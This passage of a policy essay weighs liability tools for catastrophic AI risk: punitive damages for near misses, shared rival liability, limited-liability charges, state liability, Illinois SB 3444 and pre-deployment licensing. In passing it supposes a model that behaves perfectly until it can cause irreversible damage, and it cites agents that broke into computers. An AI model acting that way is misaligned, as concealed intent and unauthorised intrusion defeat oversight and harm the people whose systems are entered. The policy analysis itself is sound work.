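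In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagines a system with a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the figure American regulators use, that risk costs $1 billion on average. If one in ten releases of such systems led to a near miss that victims could sue over, punitive damages for each near miss would have to be $10 billion to cover that cost. The example also includes a one in a million chance of human extinction. Counting eight billion deaths at the same value adds $80 billion to the average cost and $800 billion to each award, which is more than Anthropic could pay.

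A developer can therefore be judgment-proof for near misses as well as disasters. The table shows what would happen to the hypothetical developer if courts divided the $4.5 trillion shortfall among its near misses. It assumes that greater care reduces near misses and disasters by the same proportion, and it leaves out ordinary damages for the near misses.

| Near misses for each disaster | Punitive damages needed each time | Most the developer could pay | Yearly spending on care | Yearly risk of disaster |
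|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | $16.1 billion | 2% |
| 1 | $4.5 trillion | $500 billion | $23.0 billion | 1% |
| 3 | $1.5 trillion | $500 billion | $30.0 billion | 0.5% |
| 9 | $500 billion | $500 billion | $39.1 billion | 0.2% |
| 100 | $45 billion | $500 billion | $39.1 billion | 0.2% |

If there were nine or more near misses for each disaster, the rule would make the developer account for the whole shortfall in its decision while it could still pay. Weil concedes in a LawAI post that liability works poorly for dangers that are unlikely to give any warning. A model that behaved perfectly until it could do irreversible damage would belong in the first row.

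A developer might also learn to prevent the warnings without preventing the disaster. It could stop a model from making small, embarrassing intrusions into other people's computers without reducing its ability to make large ones. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says that punitive damages should depend heavily on whether preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. That would be hard to judge. For the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026, a court would have to decide which disaster they resembled and how likely it had been.

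Random jury errors reduce what a developer expects to pay when awards approach the company's assets, because the company cannot pay more than it has. If a jury that should award $450 billion is equally likely to award $100 billion or $800 billion, a developer with $500 billion expects to pay only $300 billion. This is an exception to Weil's argument that inaccurate juries are not a big worry because developers respond to the award they expect and random errors should cancel out.

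American law would also have to change, because courts currently require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and the Constitution limits how far those damages may exceed compensation. If a near miss did $1 billion of harm, $45 billion in punitive damages would probably be unconstitutional.

Punitive damages would go to the wrong people if the aim were to compensate the victims of a disaster. Those hurt in the near miss would receive far more than they lost, and the developer would have less left for anyone it injured later. A legislature could put the damages into a compensation fund instead. Weil now combines punitive damages with strict liability and an insurance requirement that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the announcement of a talk at Harvard College (2026).

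### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if a frontier developer cannot pay for all the harm it causes, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. Riskier developers would owe a larger share. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the customers of an insurer that fails.

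By itself, this rule would give a developer no new reason to be careful, because it would still lose only its own $500 billion if it caused a disaster. It would instead give the developer's rivals a reason to reduce that risk. If four rivals shared the $4.5 trillion equally, cutting the developer's risk from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent would save each of them about $20 billion a year on average. Together they could pay the developer the $23 billion a year that the extra care costs and still be $58 billion a year better off.

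Friedman expects developers to share safety tools, agree to outside audits or form a mutual insurer, and suggests exempting them from competition law so that they can. Trout describes an encouraging precedent, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect one another's plants. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. But those operators mostly sold electricity in separate territories, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers. OpenAI would hesitate to show Google an unreleased model, and Google might recommend delaying its release for commercial reasons.

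The formula for dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive. Friedman, in *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, suggests estimating each developer's riskiness from its computing power and revenue from AI products. A developer could then reduce its share by training smaller models, but not by testing them better.

The scheme is least reliable when one disaster hurts the whole industry. Insurers can usually cover a failed competitor's customers because their own businesses are still healthy. After an AI disaster, governments might switch off every frontier model, cutting the surviving developers' revenue just when they owe money under the scheme.

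If the four rivals could still pay $300 billion each, victims would collect $1.2 trillion, or 27 per cent of the shortfall. If the rivals had cooperated perfectly beforehand, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.6 per cent. If they could pay only $50 billion each, victims would collect about 4 per cent of the shortfall and the risk would fall only to about 1.4 per cent. Rivals that expected a shutdown would have a strong reason to monitor one another even without the law. Developers with other large businesses, such as Google and Meta, could pay more, but they would be guaranteeing the debts of less wealthy competitors and might lobby to keep new ones out.

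Friedman's main safeguard against moral hazard is to make the responsible developer spend everything it has before its rivals pay. But bankruptcy might interrupt useful safety work or let a less careful company buy the models, so Friedman also considers asking rivals to pay sooner. If they paid everything above $200 billion, the hypothetical developer would have the same weak incentive as under a $200 billion cap. Friedman suggests treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer, which would restore part of the incentive.

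### Charging for limited liability

Simkovic would let owners keep limited liability but charge the company something like a tax for it. For the hypothetical developer, a fair charge would equal the average shortfall, which is $45 billion a year for each percentage point of yearly risk. The developer would then spend the efficient $39.1 billion on care and pay a $9 billion charge.

This would work as well as full insurance if the government could measure the risk. A flat charge of $90 billion would not make an existing developer more careful, because the developer would owe the same amount whatever it did. The charge would still discourage a business that earned less than the harm it caused.

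Simkovic proposes to address the measurement problem by letting each company either pay the charge or give up limited liability. Companies that thought themselves safe would give up limited liability, and those that feared a large claim would pay. If most companies in an industry paid, the government would learn that insiders considered the work dangerous, and could raise the charge or write safety rules. Simkovic expects companies to choose honestly because each gets the full benefit of its own choice, while the whole industry shares the burden of any later regulation.

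Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each would know that its own choice could lead the government to regulate it. All of them might pay the charge, because few shareholders would accept even a small chance of an enormous bill, and the government would then learn little about which developer was most dangerous. The charge also does not guarantee compensation for victims. Even if the government saved $90 billion for them every year, it would need 50 years to collect $4.5 trillion.

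### Making the state of incorporation pay

American companies choose which state charters them, and states compete for the fees. In *Incorporating Responsibility*, Verstein (2024) argues that this competition encourages states to protect shareholders at victims' expense. Verstein proposes making each state pay the injury claims that the companies it charters cannot. Shareholders would keep their limited liability, but the state would have a reason to charge dangerous companies more, require insurance or demand yearly risk audits.

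Verstein's leading example is a New York taxi business whose owner split 20 cabs among ten companies with almost no assets. When one cab seriously injured a pedestrian, the court refused to make the owner pay. A state could easily cover a claim of that size. Verstein calculates that even a $1 billion bill would cost Delaware, the most popular state for incorporation, about $1,000 per resident, or half of what it earned per resident from incorporation fees in 2022.

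The $1.5 trillion shortfall in the earlier Anthropic example would cost Delaware about $1.5 million per resident, or 750 years of those fees. Like the developer, Delaware would be unable to pay, and its legislators might expect Congress to rescue it. The threat of liability could still persuade Delaware to refuse a charter to any developer without enough insurance, though the developer could move to a state with less to lose.

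A national government could bear much more of the loss. Verstein points to a space treaty, ratified by 98 countries, that makes a country pay for damage on the ground from any launch it permits, even if a private company owns the spacecraft. A similar rule for AI would give governments a financial reason to check the models they allow, but taxpayers would pay for the governments' mistakes.

### How much the developer owes

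How much shareholders would add depends on how much the developer itself owes. In the earlier example, Anthropic does $1.8 trillion of harm and has $300 billion left for victims. If the victims had a one in three chance of proving negligence, and shareholders could pay their portions in full, the average payments would be:

| Rule for the developer | Anthropic pays | Shareholders would add |
|---|---|---|
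| Negligence | $100 billion | $500 billion |
| Strict liability | $300 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Immunity | nothing | nothing |

Pro rata liability multiplies the average payment to victims by six under either of the first two rules, but it adds nothing where that payment would otherwise be zero. Friedman accepts that shared liability among rivals has the same limit.

The Future of Life Institute's model bill of July 2026 would move the law towards the second row. According to Tsalidis, developers would be strictly liable if a frontier model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did at least $1 billion of property damage. If several frontier developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover their full damages from any one of them. A developer that let anyone download a model would remain liable for foreseeable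 catastrophes for five years. Cloud companies that only supplied infrastructure would be exempt. Tsalidis's summary lists no insurance requirement and no charge on shareholders.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill also known as SB 3444, would have moved the law towards the third row. It would have shielded a developer from liability for a "critical harm" that the developer had not caused intentionally or recklessly. In most cases, the developer would also have had to publish a safety protocol and a report on each new model, and follow the protocol before release. The bill set no minimum standard for the protocol, so it resembled a negligence rule under which each company writes its own standard of care.

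Critical harm meant killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people, or causing at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be criminal for a person. A developer could therefore have owed damages if its model injured 99 people but none if it injured 100. But the protection would probably not have applied if criminals had directed a model to disable hospital computers. Weil told Fortune (2026) that the bill offered "near total protection from liability" in return for a very weak requirement.

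OpenAI said it supported the proposal, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability protection and had backed the bill for its other provisions (Miller, 2026, *It's just a bill*). Its support for the bill is therefore poor evidence that it still wants immunity.

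The Senate returned the bill to its Assignments committee on 22 May without a floor vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). BillTrack50 (2026) still listed it as in committee in July. The Daily Herald reports that the governor signed a different bill that month, SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic supported and which requires yearly outside audits. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The law may make developers more careful, but it gives victims no new right to sue.

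### Licences before deployment

An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams argues that limited liability is justified only if insurance, regulation or another source of compensation deals with the harm companies do to others. Because none of these can make up for an existential catastrophe, the essay concludes that the government must be able to stop dangerous AI before anyone uses it.

The essay called for Congress to suspend share offerings by frontier developers until it had passed a licensing law. Under that law, a developer would need independent tests before releasing a model, insurance, and a compensation fund. The government could order a pause regardless of the developer's computing contracts, which would matter to a company that must pay for computing even when it delays a model. The essay also warned that once pension and index funds held the shares, millions of households would have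 a reason to oppose any slowdown. Anthropic went ahead with its offering in November.

A licence can require care from a developer that has no money to pay damages, and it does not depend on near misses. A regulator that knew the hypothetical developer's risks could order it to spend $39.1 billion a year on care. But if the regulator thought the risk was a tenth of its true size, it would require only $16.1 billion, the amount the developer already spends. An AI company usually knows more about its models than the government does, so this mistake is plausible.

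*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) rejects the view that liability should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Liability gives the developer a reason to use what it knows, even when the government cannot say which precautions would work. Weil does not oppose safety rules, but wants legislators to state that following them does not protect a company from lawsuits. The Illinois bill would instead have let compliance protect a company.

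Licensing has the stronger case for a disaster that would come without warning and leave nobody to sue. But the essay's proposal would require a licence only for companies that sell shares to the public, including those already listed, such as Alphabet and Meta. A developer that stayed private could release the same model without one. Congress could close this gap by requiring a licence to train or release a frontier model, whoever owned the company.
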